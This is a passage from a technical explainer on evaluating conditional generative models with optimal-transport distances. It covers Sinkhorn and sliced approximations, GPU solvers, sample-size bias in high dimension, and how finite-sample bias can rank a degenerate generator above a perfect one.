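5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the row totals are also correct to within a tolerance.

Each round takes about n² simple operations, which GPUs can do in parallel. A smaller ε brings the coupling closer to the exact one but generally requires more rounds. It can also make entries of K too small to represent. At ε = 0.01 squared minutes, two delays three minutes apart have K_ij = e^(−900), which rounds to zero in double precision. Implementations can avoid this by working with the logarithms of u and v.

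For squared distances, √ε is a length in the units of the data. *FlashSinkhorn 2* (Ye, Lim and colleagues, 2026) calls it the blur, because the kernel falls to 1/e at this distance. For the weekend delays, ε = 9 means a blur of three minutes, the same as the gap between neighbouring delays.

### Why the smoothed cost needs correcting

The smoothed cost is not a distance, because it is positive even between a distribution and itself. The Sinkhorn divergence subtracts these self-costs:

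$$S_\varepsilon(P,Q)=\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,Q)-\tfrac12\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,P)-\tfrac12\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(Q,Q)$$

If P = Q, the three terms cancel. For the costs used in W1 and W2, the result is never negative and is zero only when P = Q.

The correction can change which generator scores better. The table compares the perfect weekend generator with one that always outputs 4, using the squared distance as the cost.

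| ε | Smoothed cost, perfect | Smoothed cost, always 4 | Sinkhorn divergence, perfect | Sinkhorn divergence, always 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 6 | 0 | 5.45 |
| 9 | 6.30 | 6 | 0 | 2.85 |
| 100 | 11.28 | 6 | 0 | 0.36 |

At ε = 9, the uncorrected cost is already lower for the generator that always outputs 4 than for the perfect generator. As ε grows, the coupling approaches the independent one, and the smoothed cost approaches the mean squared error, which is 12 for the perfect generator. The correction terms remove the two variances from this limit, leaving only the squared difference between the means. Both generators have a mean of 4 minutes, so a heavily smoothed Sinkhorn divergence gives them nearly the same score. The correction guarantees that a perfect generator scores zero, but ε must still be small enough for the divergence to detect the differences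 that matter.

Papers and implementations sometimes use the same name for different quantities. *Learning Embeddings into Entropic Wasserstein Spaces* (2019) uses "Sinkhorn divergence" for the smoothed cost without the correction. Some implementations also drop the entropy term after solving and return only Σγ_ijM_ij, which is 3.13 for the perfect generator at ε = 9.

Stopping the solver early is another source of error, because the coupling's row or column totals may not yet match the sample weights. Ye and colleagues ran their own solver and the multiscale solver in the GeomLoss library on 32 synthetic problems, with a target of 0.005 for the summed error in the row or column totals. Their solver met the target on all 32 problems, while GeomLoss met it on 10. On one problem with about two million points on each side, GeomLoss stopped with an error of 0.054, or about 5% of the total mass.

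### The sliced distance

The sliced Wasserstein distance uses the fact that transport on a line only requires sorting. The algorithm draws a random direction θ, a vector of length 1, and projects every reference and output onto it. It then sorts the two lists of projections, matches them in order and averages the p-th powers of the gaps. After repeating this for L directions, it averages the results and takes the p-th root:

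$$SW_p^p(P,Q)\approx\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}W_p^p\big(\theta_l\cdot P,\;\theta_l\cdot Q\big)$$

where θ·P is the distribution of the projected references. For n samples in d dimensions, the projections take about Lnd steps and the sorting about Ln log n, and the algorithm never forms an n × n matrix. With 10,000 samples a side, 100 dimensions and 1,000 directions, this comes to a few billion steps, against about 10^12 for an exact solver.

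Sliced W2 is on a smaller scale than ordinary W2. Projecting a d-dimensional vector onto a random direction keeps on average only 1/d of its squared length, so projecting the optimal coupling shows that the sliced W2 is at most W2/√d. It equals W2/√d when every output is off by the same vector. For a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values, such an error with a W2 of 1 has a sliced W2 of about 0.018. A tester can compare the sliced distances of two generators on the same data, but not a sliced distance with a published W2.

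The sliced distance averaged over all directions is zero only if the two distributions are equal. Using a finite number of directions adds random error, which is easier to control if the same directions are used for every generator. Slicing within each condition gives a sliced per-condition distance, and slicing the pairs (c, x) gives a sliced joint distance.

### Averaging over small batches

Another way to save time is to divide the samples into batches, compute an exact distance for each batch and average the results. Splitting 10,000 samples from each distribution into 100 batches of 100 cuts the work from about 10^12 steps to 10^8.

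However, each reference can then match only the outputs in its own batch. Together, the batch matchings form a valid matching of the full sets, but usually not the best one, so the average of W_p^p over the batches is never below the full-sample value. With more batches of the same size, the average converges to the expected distance between two sets of that size, not to the distance between P and Q. With batches of one, the average squared distance is the mean squared error, which converges to 12 for the perfect weekend generator. With batches of two, the average converges to 8.44.

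Papp and Sherlock prove that the squared empirical W2 overestimates the true value on average at any sample size. If the tester computes it on small batches, this bias stays large however much data is available. Cheng and Schwing point out that a random batch of b samples from k equally common classes contains about b/k samples per class. With ten classes, a batch of 100 contains about ten samples per class.

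Panaretos and Zemel mention a related shortcut, which is to draw s of the n points from each side and compute the distance between these smaller sets. This estimate has a similar excess, but it is easy to describe accurately as an empirical distance on s samples.

### How large a problem can solvers handle?

Until recently these approximations were hard to avoid beyond tens of thousands of points. In 2025, Kemertas, Farahmand and Jepson (2025), in *A Truncated Newton Method for Optimal Transport*, solved a problem with about a million points approximately on GPUs, using weak smoothing. Several solvers from 2026 go further or dispense with smoothing:

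| Solver | Problem | Points per side | Dimensions | Hardware | Time and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELLO | Unsmoothed | 1,281,167 | 8,192 | One H100 | 42 minutes, 41.6 GiB |
| Bregman Douglas–Rachford | Unsmoothed, any stored cost matrix | 65,536 | Any | One A100 | 64.8 GiB |
| FlashSinkhorn 2 | Smoothed | 134 million | 3 | One A100 | Under 2.5 hours, within 80 GB |

HELLO is the most useful of these for testing generators of images or other large outputs. *Dual-guided Hierarchical Edge Localization for Large-scale Optimal Transport Across Dimensions* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that an optimal coupling needs very few pairs. The solver keeps a short list of candidate pairs and solves the linear program on that list to obtain prices. It then checks the prices against every possible pair, computing the costs as it goes, and adds the pairs that violate the rule most.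 It stops when the largest relative error in the totals, the prices or the gap between the two bounds falls below 10^(−6). It gets a good starting list by first solving smaller problems on random subsamples.

For about a million points in 2,048 dimensions, HELLO took 453 seconds and 8.7 GiB. These runs matched random Gaussian points to features of ImageNet photographs, so times could differ when the two sets are very similar. Xia and colleagues also tested ordinary Sinkhorn on problems with known solutions and 65,536 points a side, and its transport cost was off by 0.3% to 0.8% with ε set to 0.001 on normalized costs. Peyré (2025) stresses in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* that numerical error must be considered together with statistical error, so this may be accurate enough for many tests.

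Xu and Ma (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Bregman Douglas–Rachford Splitting for Discrete Optimal Transport*, store the whole cost matrix in the version listed above, which suits ground metrics with no simple formula in the coordinates. Their update resembles Sinkhorn's, but the kernel changes between iterations so that the method targets the unsmoothed problem. Mathematicians do not yet fully understand when the method converges, but the solver checks the duality gap between its coupling and a feasible dual solution before it stops, so a user can tell whether a given answer is good.

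FlashSinkhorn 2 handles so many points by skipping pairs that are too far apart to exchange much mass. Ye and colleagues limit it to three dimensions or fewer because the number of points within the blur grows exponentially with the dimension, leaving few pairs to skip. They tested it on particles from a simulation of the universe. Its predecessor, *FlashSinkhorn* (2026), processes every pair but recomputes the costs in small tiles instead of storing them. It ran up to 32 times faster than earlier solvers that also avoid storing the costs.

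### What to report about the computation

Two testers with the same samples can publish very different numbers, so a score needs the following details:

| Choice | What to report |
|---|---|
| Solver | Name, version and stopping tolerance, and whether the run met it |
| Smoothing | ε, any rescaling of the costs, and whether the score includes the entropy and correction terms |
| Number of samples | References and outputs per condition, and the size and number of any batches |
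| Slicing | Number of directions, and whether all generators shared them |
| Scaling of the data | Units or standardization of every coordinate |
| Power | W2 or its square, and whether averaging came before or after the root |

Many solvers, including Xu and Ma's, divide all costs by the largest one, so the smoothing produced by a normalized ε depends on the samples. For the generator that outputs 2, 3 or 9 minutes, the largest squared distance to a reference is 64, so a normalized ε of 0.001 is 0.064 squared minutes. If a single output were 107 minutes instead of 9, the same setting would be 11.2 squared minutes, which means smoothing on a scale of more than three minutes for all the outputs. A tester can prevent this by fixing both ε and the scaling from the reference data and using them for every generator.

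Papers name these distances inconsistently, so it is easy to miss whether a reported value is the distance or a power of it. For example, Cheng and Schwing compare 10,000 generated points with 10,000 true ones and report the squared W2 under the name "2-Wasserstein distance". Their best score with two classes is 0.018, which corresponds to a W2 of about 0.13.

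## How many samples are needed in high dimension?

Even a perfect generator has a positive empirical distance on average, because two finite sets of independent draws from the same distribution differ by chance. This average is the noise floor. For the weekend trains, which are 1, 4 or 7 minutes late, the W1 floor is about 1 minute with 10 delays in each set, 0.32 minutes with 100, and 0.03 minutes with 10,000. For outputs with many coordinates, the floor can fall so slowly that no practical number of samples brings it near zero.

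### Why the error is upward on average

A sample mean is too high about as often as it is too low, but an empirical Wasserstein distance is too high on average. To see why, write P_n for a set of n references and Q_n for a set of n outputs, all for the same condition, and suppose a tester repeats the test many times with fresh samples. Each run has its own optimal coupling. Averaged over all possible runs, these couplings give a coupling of the true distributions P and Q, because sample sets average out to the distribution they come from. As Panaretos and Zemel point out, the couplings form a convex set and the cost is linear in the coupling. The average coupling therefore costs exactly the average of the individual costs. The true distance is a minimum over all couplings of P and Q, so it cannot be larger:

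$$\mathbb{E}\big[W_p^p(P_n,Q_n)\big]\;\ge\;W_p^p(P,Q)$$

The inequality holds for W1 and the squared W2, but taking the square root can reverse it. Suppose every train is on time and the generator outputs a delay of 100 minutes once in 10,000 draws. The true squared W2 is 1, so W2 is 1 minute. Most tests with 100 outputs include no delay and give a distance of 0, while about one in a hundred includes a single delay and gives 10 minutes. The squared distance therefore averages 1, but W2 averages only 0.1 minutes.

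The triangle inequality limits the error in either direction:

$$|W_p(P_n,Q_n)-W_p(P,Q)|\;\le\;W_p(P_n,P)+W_p(Q_n,Q)$$

The error therefore depends on how far a sample lies from the distribution it was drawn from. For W1, the noise floor is between one and two times the expected value of W1(P_n, P), so a tester with n references can lower it by at most half, even by drawing unlimited outputs from the generator.

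### The rate in each dimension

Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, bound this distance for outputs with d coordinates. If the outputs are bounded, or at least have light enough tails, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[W_p^p(P_n,P)\big]\;\le\;C\times\begin{cases}n^{-1/2}&\text{if } d<2p\\ n^{-1/2}\log(1+n)&\text{if } d=2p\\ n^{-p/d}&\text{if } d>2p\end{cases}$$

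where C depends on p, d and the scale and tails of the outputs, but not on n. After taking the root, the bounds shrink at these rates:

| Dimension d | W1 | W2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/4) |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) log n | n^(−1/4) |
| 3 | n^(−1/3) | n^(−1/4) |
| 4 | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/4) √(log n) |
| 5 or more | n^(−1/d) | n^(−1/d) |

The slow W2 rate in low dimension comes from distributions with gaps. Suppose a distribution has half its mass at each of two points a distance D apart. In a sample of 10,000, the share at the first point typically differs from one half by about 0.004, so matching the sample to the distribution requires moving that much mass a distance D. W1 is then about 0.004D, but W2 is the square root of 0.004D², or about 0.06D.

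If the outputs have finite moments only up to order q, their heavy tails add a term of order n^(−(q−p)/q) to the bound on W_p^p, because the sample misses rare extreme values that account for a noticeable part of the transport cost. With q = 3, the bound on W2 cannot shrink faster than n^(−1/6), and below six dimensions the tail term is the slower of the two. The floor may therefore be high for rainfall totals or insurance losses, even with one or two coordinates.

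### Counting the balls that cover the space

The rate n^(−1/d) follows from how little of a high-dimensional space n points can cover. Let P be uniform on a ball of radius R. A smaller ball of radius r has (r/R)^d of the volume, so n such balls, one around each sample, contain at most n(r/R)^d of the mass. All the remaining mass has to travel farther than r to reach any sample. Integrating over r gives

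$$W_1(P_n,P)\;\ge\;\frac{d}{d+1}\,R\,n^{-1/d}$$

This holds wherever the n points are, so even the best possible placement cannot beat it. For a ball of diameter 1, the lower bound takes these values:

| Samples n | d = 3 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.038 | 0.228 | 0.462 |
| 1 million | 0.0038 | 0.114 | 0.431 |
| 1 billion | 0.00038 | 0.057 | 0.402 |

In 100 dimensions, a typical point of this ball lies 0.495 from the centre. With a billion samples, the average distance from such a point to the nearest sample is still at least 0.4.

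To halve n^(−1/d), a tester must multiply n by 2^d, which is 1,024 in dimension 10 and about 10^30 in dimension 100. In dimension 100, even reducing n^(−1/d) by 10% takes about 38,000 times as many samples.

Every distribution with a density on d-dimensional space, not just the uniform distribution on a ball, has an expected W1(P_n, P) of at least order n^(−1/d). Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, credit this observation to Richard Dudley, who made it in the late 1960s. Since W1 never exceeds W2, the same lower bound holds for W2.

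In high dimension, n^(−1/d) falls so slowly that the constant in front of it also matters. *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* (Fournier, 2022) gives explicit upper bounds. For any distribution inside a ball of diameter 1, the expected W1(P_n, P) is at most 5.73 n^(−1/10) in dimension 10 and 4.47 n^(−1/100) in dimension 100. The first bound is below 1, the diameter of the ball, only when n exceeds about 38 million. For the uniform distribution, Fournier gives a limiting lower constant between 0.44 and 0.5, so the upper bounds may be more than ten times too large. They prove that the expected distance eventually falls, but they are too loose to predict its value for a particular dataset, so a tester has to measure it.

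Repeating the test does not reveal that the estimate is too high. *Sharp Convergence Rates for Empirical Optimal Transport with Smooth Costs* (Manole and Niles-Weed, 2021) notes that the empirical transport cost varies around its average by only about n^(−1/2), whatever the dimension. In high dimension, ten runs with fresh samples can agree to two decimal places while all being far above the true distance, and error bars computed from those runs measure only their spread.

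### When the data have fewer dimensions than coordinates

A small colour image has 3,072 pixel values, but photographs of one object under changing light and camera angle may vary in only a handful of ways. Weed and Bach prove that this smaller number determines how fast W_p(P_n, P) shrinks as n grows. In their definition, data have intrinsic dimension k if the number of balls of diameter ε needed to cover them grows like ε^(−k) as ε shrinks. A curve has k = 1 however many coordinates its points have. If P is spread over a well-behaved set, such as a smooth surface, without concentrating on a smaller set, the expected W_p(P_n, P) shrinks like n^(−1/k) when k is greater than 2p. With k = 5, halving this expected distance takes 32 times as many samples.

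Real data rarely lie exactly on such a surface, since a little pixel noise gives them a density in all 3,072 dimensions. The slow rate must then apply eventually, but perhaps only at sample sizes nobody reaches. Weed and Bach show that if all outputs lie within ε of a k-dimensional set, the faster rate holds until n reaches about (3ε)^(−k). For k = 5 and ε equal to 1% of the data's diameter, that is about 41 million samples.

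Clustered data behave similarly. If the outputs fall into m tight clusters of radius Δ, the first task is to estimate each cluster's share of the outputs, which is easy. As long as n is at most m/(4Δ²), the expected W1 is at most 12√(m/n), regardless of dimension. With ten clusters of radius 0.01 in a space of diameter 1, this bound holds for up to 25,000 samples.

A tester can roughly estimate the effective dimension by computing the floor at several sample sizes. Doubling n multiplies n^(−1/k) by 2^(−1/k), a fall of 13% for k = 5 and under 1% for k = 100.

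### When the two distributions differ

The sampling error for an imperfect generator can be much smaller than the noise floor, which is the error for a perfect one. *Empirical Optimal Transport between Different Measures Adapts to Lower Complexity* (Hundrieser, Staudt and Munk, 2022) proves that the simpler of the two distributions determines how fast the error shrinks as the sample size n grows. If one of them lies on a k-dimensional surface with k greater than 2, the error of the empirical W1 is at most of order n^(−1/k), even if the other fills the whole space. If one takes only finitely many values, the error of the transport cost is of order n^(−1/2).

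In one of their examples, the references lie in a plane and the outputs fill a three-dimensional cube. For squared distances, transport splits into projecting each output straight down onto the plane and then matching the projected points to the references within the plane. The first step contributes the average squared height of the outputs above the plane, which is easy to estimate, so only the two-dimensional matching remains difficult.

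This helps when estimating a distance but makes it harder to compare generators. A generator that produces only a few distinct outputs has a score with little sampling error, while a perfect generator's score includes the full noise floor. The upward bias therefore differs between generators even with the same references and the same n.

Manole and Niles-Weed show that separation between the distributions also helps. Suppose the generator's only fault is to shift every output by the same vector z. Expanding the square in the transport cost gives

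$$\mathbb{E}\big[W_2^2(P_n,Q_n)\big]=\|z\|^2+\mathbb{E}\big[W_2^2(P_n,P_n')\big]$$

where P_n′ is a second, independent sample from P. The cross term involves only the difference between two sample means, which averages to zero. If the shift has length 1 and the root-mean-square noise floor is 0.3, the squared score averages 1.09 and its root is 1.04, well below the 1.3 that the floor and the shift would give if they simply added.

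Manole and Niles-Weed extend this conclusion to general pairs of bounded distributions in five or more dimensions. If the true W2 is at least δ, the expected error of the empirical W2 is at most of order n^(−2/d)/δ. This is a large improvement over n^(−1/d), but high dimensions remain hard because halving n^(−2/d) takes 32 times as many samples in dimension 10 and about 10^15 times as many in dimension 100. The advantage also shrinks as generators improve, because the bound is smaller than n^(−1/d) only while δ is larger than about n^(−1/d). For W1, the guarantee remains n^(−1/d) unless the references and outputs occupy separate regions, because the unsquared distance has a kink at zero, where the expansion fails.

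### Could a better estimator avoid the problem?

The empirical distance is the obvious estimate, but another estimator might be more accurate with the same samples. The minimax error limits how much more accurate it can be in the worst case. This is the smallest error that any estimator can guarantee for every distribution in a broad class.

*Minimax Rates of Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance* (Singh and Póczos, 2018) shows that, without further assumptions, smoothing or reweighting the samples typically cannot estimate a distribution at a better rate than the raw sample does. *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model* (Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2019) shows that in high dimension, estimating only the distance between P and Q is hardly easier than estimating both distributions, since the empirical distance already has nearly the best possible rate. Manole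 and Niles-Weed prove the matching result for squared W2 and similar smooth costs, where no estimator can guarantee a rate much better than n^(−2/d).

These are worst-case results, and assumptions about the data can allow faster rates. According to Hundrieser and colleagues, if P and Q have very smooth densities, an estimator that first fits those densities can approach a rate of n^(−1/2), but it is harder to compute. Niles-Weed and Rigollet assume instead that the two distributions differ only within a low-dimensional subspace. An estimator can then avoid the curse of dimensionality, but they conjecture that no computationally efficient estimator can. Neither assumption is easy to defend for a generator whose errors could be anywhere.

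### Distances with a faster rate

Another option is to use a different distance. In its dual form, W1 compares samples using 1-Lipschitz test functions. In high dimension, these functions are flexible enough to be high near each reference in the sample and low near each output, even when both come from the same distribution. Distances with a more restricted set of test functions overfit less, but they are also less sensitive to some real differences.

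The clearest case is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), or kernel distance. It uses a similarity function k(x, x′), called a kernel, such as the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2h²) with width h. Vayer and Gribonval (2021), in *Controlling Wasserstein Distances by Kernel Norms with Application to Compressive Statistical Learning*, define it by

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x_1,x_2)+\mathbb{E}\,k(x_1',x_2')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x_1,x_1')$$

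where x₁ and x₂ are independent references and x₁′ and x₂′ are independent outputs. Applying the formula to two sets of n samples from the same distribution gives an expected squared MMD of

$$\frac{2}{n}\big(\mathbb{E}\,k(x_1,x_1)-\mathbb{E}\,k(x_1,x_2)\big)$$

For the Gaussian kernel this is at most 2/n in any dimension, so 10,000 samples a side give a floor of at most 0.014.

However, a small MMD does not guarantee a small Wasserstein distance. Vayer and Gribonval show that, without restrictions on the distributions, no power of the MMD for standard kernels bounds W_p. For example, if 1% of the mass moves a distance L, W1 can be as large as 0.01L, which grows without limit as L increases, but the MMD with a Gaussian kernel never exceeds 0.0142. The MMD is also not in minutes or any other unit of the data, and it depends on the kernel width h. If h is far below the typical spacing of the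 outputs, k is close to zero for nearly every pair, and the MMD is close to zero regardless of how good the generator is.

Nietert, Goldfeld and Kato (2021) note in *Smooth p-Wasserstein Distance* that the sliced distance, which averages one-dimensional distances over random directions, also has a sampling error of order n^(−1/2). However, slicing can shrink the difference between two distributions more than it shrinks the sampling error. Suppose the outputs have 100 independent coordinates. In both the references and the generator's outputs, 99 of them are standard normal. The last is −1 or 1 with equal probability in the references but standard normal in the generator's outputs. The true W2 is 0.64. A random direction has only a small component along the faulty coordinate, so the projected distributions are almost identical, and the sliced W2 is about 0.0002.

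With 10,000 samples per side, chance differences between the sample means alone make the sliced floor at least 0.014, and reducing this contribution to 0.0002 takes about 50 million samples per side. Ordinary W2 does no better on this example, because its floor at 10,000 samples is above 10. A histogram of the last coordinate would show the error immediately.

Nietert and colleagues instead add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to both distributions before computing W_p. If the tails are light enough, the expected smoothed distance between a sample of n points and its distribution is of order n^(−1/2) in every dimension. Smoothing blurs any detail finer than σ, and as σ grows, only the difference between the means remains. The smoothed distance never exceeds the original, but it can be smaller by up to 2σ√(d + 2p + 2), which is about 2.1 for W2 in 100 dimensions with σ = 0.1.

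The Gaussian-smoothed distance is also difficult to compute. The smoothed distributions have densities, so a solver for finite point sets has to approximate them with noisy copies of the samples, and the approximation error shrinks at the same n^(−1/d) rate, where n is now the number of copies. Nietert and colleagues give an upper bound on the smoothed W2 that avoids this problem. The bound is a kernel distance, which a tester can compute directly, multiplied by a factor. For 100 standard normal coordinates and σ = 1, that factor is 2e^25, or about 10^11, and they regard the comparison as a theoretical tool.

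The Sinkhorn divergence lies between kernel and transport distances. For a fixed smoothing parameter ε, a smooth cost and bounded outputs, Nietert and colleagues give a sampling error of order n^(−1/2) for the smoothed transport cost. The divergence combines three such costs, so its error has the same order. A tester cannot keep this rate while shrinking ε to recover the unsmoothed distance, because the constant in front of n^(−1/2) cannot stay bounded as ε goes to zero. If it did, the unsmoothed cost would have the same rate, which the lower bounds above rule out. The same argument applies to σ in the Gaussian-smoothed distance.

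| Distance | Sampling error | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| W1 or W2 | About n^(−1/d) at the floor when d is at least 5 | Nothing, but it needs the most samples |
| Sinkhorn divergence, fixed ε | n^(−1/2), with a constant that grows as ε shrinks | Differences finer than the blur √ε |
| Sliced | n^(−1/2) | Sensitivity to errors that few directions show |
| Gaussian-smoothed, fixed σ | n^(−1/2), with a constant that grows as σ shrinks | Differences finer than σ, and easy computation |
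| MMD with a Gaussian kernel | n^(−1/2) | The units of the data, and any general bound on W1 or W2 |

A faster rate does not by itself mean that a test needs fewer samples. A test can detect a fault only if the distance produced by that fault is large compared with the noise, and switching to a different distance changes both that value and the noise.

### Splitting the samples over conditions

A per-condition distance has to share its samples among the conditions. With a budget of n references and n outputs and K equally common conditions, each condition gets n/K of each. Its floor is then of order

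$$\left(\frac{n}{K}\right)^{-1/d}=K^{1/d}\,n^{-1/d}$$

so splitting raises the floor by a factor of about K^(1/d). With 1,000 conditions this factor is 10 in dimension 3, 2 in dimension 10 and 1.07 in dimension 100. Splitting does little harm in 100 dimensions only because the floor there hardly depends on the number of samples in the first place. For W1 in one dimension, the factor is √K.

Averaging over conditions does not bring the floor back down. Suppose a tester has 1,000 reference delays and 1,000 generated ones, spread evenly over 100 stations that all have delays of 1, 4 or 7 minutes. Each station has 10 reference and 10 generated delays, and a perfect generator's W1 there averages about 1 minute. The average over all 100 stations is also about 1 minute, and it typically varies by less than 0.1 minutes between tests, because averaging reduces the random variation but not the bias.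 A single comparison of all 1,000 reference delays with all 1,000 generated ones would have a floor of 0.1 minutes, but this pooled distance could not detect swapped stations.

The factor K^(1/d) applies when the outputs for one condition are as spread out as the pooled outputs, but they are often less spread out. The floor is proportional to the spread of P(x|c), so if the outputs for each condition cover half the range of the pooled outputs, the per-condition floor is half what the formula gives. The intrinsic dimension may also be lower within a condition, because fixing c removes some of the ways outputs can vary.

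If their outputs are equally spread out, conditions with fewer samples have higher floors. In dimension 10, a class with 100 samples has a floor about 1.6 times that of a class with 10,000. A list of per-class distances can therefore make the rare classes look worst even when the generator is equally good at all of them. Using the same number of samples for every class removes this effect, but it raises every class's floor to that of the rarest class.

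The joint distance does not require dividing the samples among conditions, but it compares pairs (c, x), which have more dimensions than x alone. If the condition c has q continuous components and all coordinates vary freely, the floor of the joint distance falls like n^(−1/(d+q)) when d + q is at least 5. In the particle-physics dataset of Dumbre and Dube, the condition alone has 26 components.

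With one reference and one output per condition, the per-condition distance between the samples does not converge to the true value. *Causal Partial Identification via Conditional Optimal Transport* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in medical and economic studies that compare outcomes with and without a treatment for people with the same characteristics. In the paper's example, the two outcome distributions are identical, so the true distance is zero. But each condition has only one possible pairing, so as n grows the computed value converges to the average distance between two independent outcomes. For the weekend trains, this average is 2.67 minutes for a perfect generator, however many weekends the tester records.

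Lin and colleagues restore convergence by dividing the space of conditions into cells and treating all conditions in a cell as the same. With 10,000 samples and two condition variables between 0 and 1, cells of width 0.1 would hold about 100 samples each. Wider cells hold more samples and have a lower noise floor, but they mix conditions whose true distributions differ. As the total number of samples grows, the cells must shrink slowly enough that the number of samples in each still increases. The method also works only if P(x|c) changes continuously with c.

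## Can a worse generator get a better score?

Finite samples raise a generator's score by an amount that depends on how much its outputs vary. Because this amount differs between generators, it can change their ranking, and in high dimension it can put a useless generator ahead of a perfect one.

### A perfect generator that loses

Suppose that, for one condition, the reference distribution is a standard normal in 1,000 dimensions, so each reference is a list of 1,000 independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. A tester computes the squared W2 between 100 references and 100 generated outputs.

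One generator always outputs the mean, a list of zeros. Every reference has to move to zero, and the squared length of a reference averages 1,000, so the score is close to 1,000. The generator's true squared W2 is also 1,000.

A perfect generator draws from the same distribution as the references, so its true distance is 0. To see its score, expand the square for any matching σ:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\|x_i-x'_{\sigma(i)}\|^2=\frac1n\sum_i\|x_i\|^2+\frac1n\sum_i\|x'_i\|^2-\frac2n\sum_i x_i\cdot x'_{\sigma(i)}$$

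The first two terms on the right are about 1,000 each for any matching. A good matching can lower the score only by increasing the inner products in the last term, and these are small because independent vectors in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The inner product of two such vectors has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 32. The best matching of 100 pairs raises the average inner product to about 75, which lowers the score from 2,000 to about 1,850.

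The perfect generator therefore scores 1,850, while the generator that always outputs zeros scores 1,000. Pairing samples at random would give a mean squared error of 2,000, and the best matching lowers this by only 7.5%. With more samples, the perfect generator would eventually get the lower score, but this would take more than 10^50 samples from each distribution.

The same problem occurs for generators between these two. Suppose a generator outputs standard normal vectors multiplied by s, so that s = 1 is perfect and s = 0 gives only zeros. The true squared W2 is 1,000(1 − s)², but the expected score with 100 samples is about 1,000 + 1,000s² − 150s.

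| Spread of the outputs, s | True squared W2 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.075 | 856 | 994 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 1,175 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,850 |

A developer who chose s to minimize the score would pick 0.075, which gives the outputs 7.5% of the correct spread. As s increases from 0.075 to 1, the outputs get closer to the true distribution, but the score steadily gets worse.

### Reversals in one dimension

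High dimension makes the reversal severe, but it can happen even when an output is a single 0 or 1. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues, 2017) studies this case with m references and a generator whose distribution is known exactly. Suppose 1 means a train is late, trains are late with probability 0.9, and the tester has records of five trains, so m = 5. If a share θ̂ of the five were late and the generator outputs 1 with probability θ, W1 is |θ̂ − θ|.

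The correct generator, with θ = 0.9, scores 0.118 on average. A generator whose trains are always late gets a better average score, 0.1, because all five recorded trains are late 59% of the time and it then scores 0. In general, the θ with the lowest average score is the median of θ̂, whereas the true probability is its mean. When the true probability is 0.6, the best-scoring θ is 1 with one reference and 2/3 with six.

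The error in θ is always less than 1/m, so it shrinks as references accumulate, but rare outcomes remain a problem. Bellemare and colleagues prove that for any m, the best-scoring generator for some variable distributions always gives the same output. With 100 references, this happens whenever one of the two outcomes has a probability below about 0.7%. A generator that never produces that outcome then scores better on average than one that produces it at the correct rate. Drawing more outputs from the generator doesn't help, because this calculation already assumes unlimited outputs.

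Bellemare and colleagues suspected that this bias also affects trained conditional generators. They trained a Wasserstein GAN to complete the right half of a face from the left half, and its completions for a given face were almost identical. This explanation is uncertain because the critic in such a network may not be computing a Wasserstein distance. In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) trained a critic of the same type on two fixed sets of 10,000 small photographs. After correction for the critic's slope, its estimate was about a tenth of the true distance of 41.21.

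### Real faces against cluster centres

Stanczuk and colleagues also tested for reversals directly, using CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. They took three fixed batches of images and computed the average W1 from each to 100 random batches of real faces, using pixelwise distances:

| Batch | Average W1 to batches of real faces |
|---|---|
| The average face, repeated | 47.91 |
| Cluster centres | 39.44 |
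| Real faces | Higher than both |

The cluster centres come from geometric k-medians, which chooses k images, where k is the batch size, to minimize the total distance from the photographs to their nearest centres. The centres are blurry composites, but a generator that produced only these would score better than one that produced real photographs.

The centres do so well because the distribution on the k-medians centres, weighted by cluster size, has the smallest W1 to the full dataset of any distribution on k points. Points in the middle of clusters leave the shortest distances to travel. Randomly drawn faces lie farther from the cluster centres, each with lighting and a pose that few others share. Stanczuk and colleagues found the same reversal for standard normal data, where repeating the mean scored better than a true sample in more than about 15 dimensions.

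When the critic accurately estimated the W1 distance between batches during training, the generator produced blurry faces that resembled the cluster centres. A standard Wasserstein GAN estimated this distance poorly but produced realistic faces. These networks are old, but their quality does not affect the comparison of batches, which involves no trained generator.

Sampling error is only part of the explanation for the blurry faces. Stanczuk and colleagues also trained with the Sinkhorn divergence, whose noise floor was near zero with 500 samples in a 20-dimensional test, and the faces were still blurry. They blame the pixelwise ground metric, a problem that correcting for sample size cannot fix.

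### Comparing references with references

The simplest check is to measure the noise floor:

1. Set aside a second, independent set of references for the same condition.
2. Make it the same size as the set of outputs.
3. Compute its distance to the first set of references, with the same solver and settings as for the generator.
4. Repeat with different splits, if there are enough references, and average.

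A perfect generator should score close to this baseline. In the 1,000-dimensional example the baseline is 1,850, so a score as low as 1,000 shows that the outputs vary too little. A tester who treats every score below the baseline as a success would accept the generator that outputs only zeros.

The sizes have to match because the floor depends on both sample sizes. Hung (2026), in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, calculates this floor for survey answers with two options, coded 0 and 1. With 100 answers in each group and an even split between the options, the W1 floor is about 0.056. Some researchers instead split their N references in half and use the distance between the halves as the baseline for comparing all N references with M outputs. If M equals N, this baseline is about 1.4 times the true floor. If M is a tenth of N, it is only about 0.6 times the true floor, so a perfect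 generator can look faulty.

A tester who reports a distance for each condition also needs a baseline for each, because sample size and spread can differ between conditions. The main drawback is that these baselines use up references, and rare conditions may have too few to spare.

### Subtracting the distances within each set

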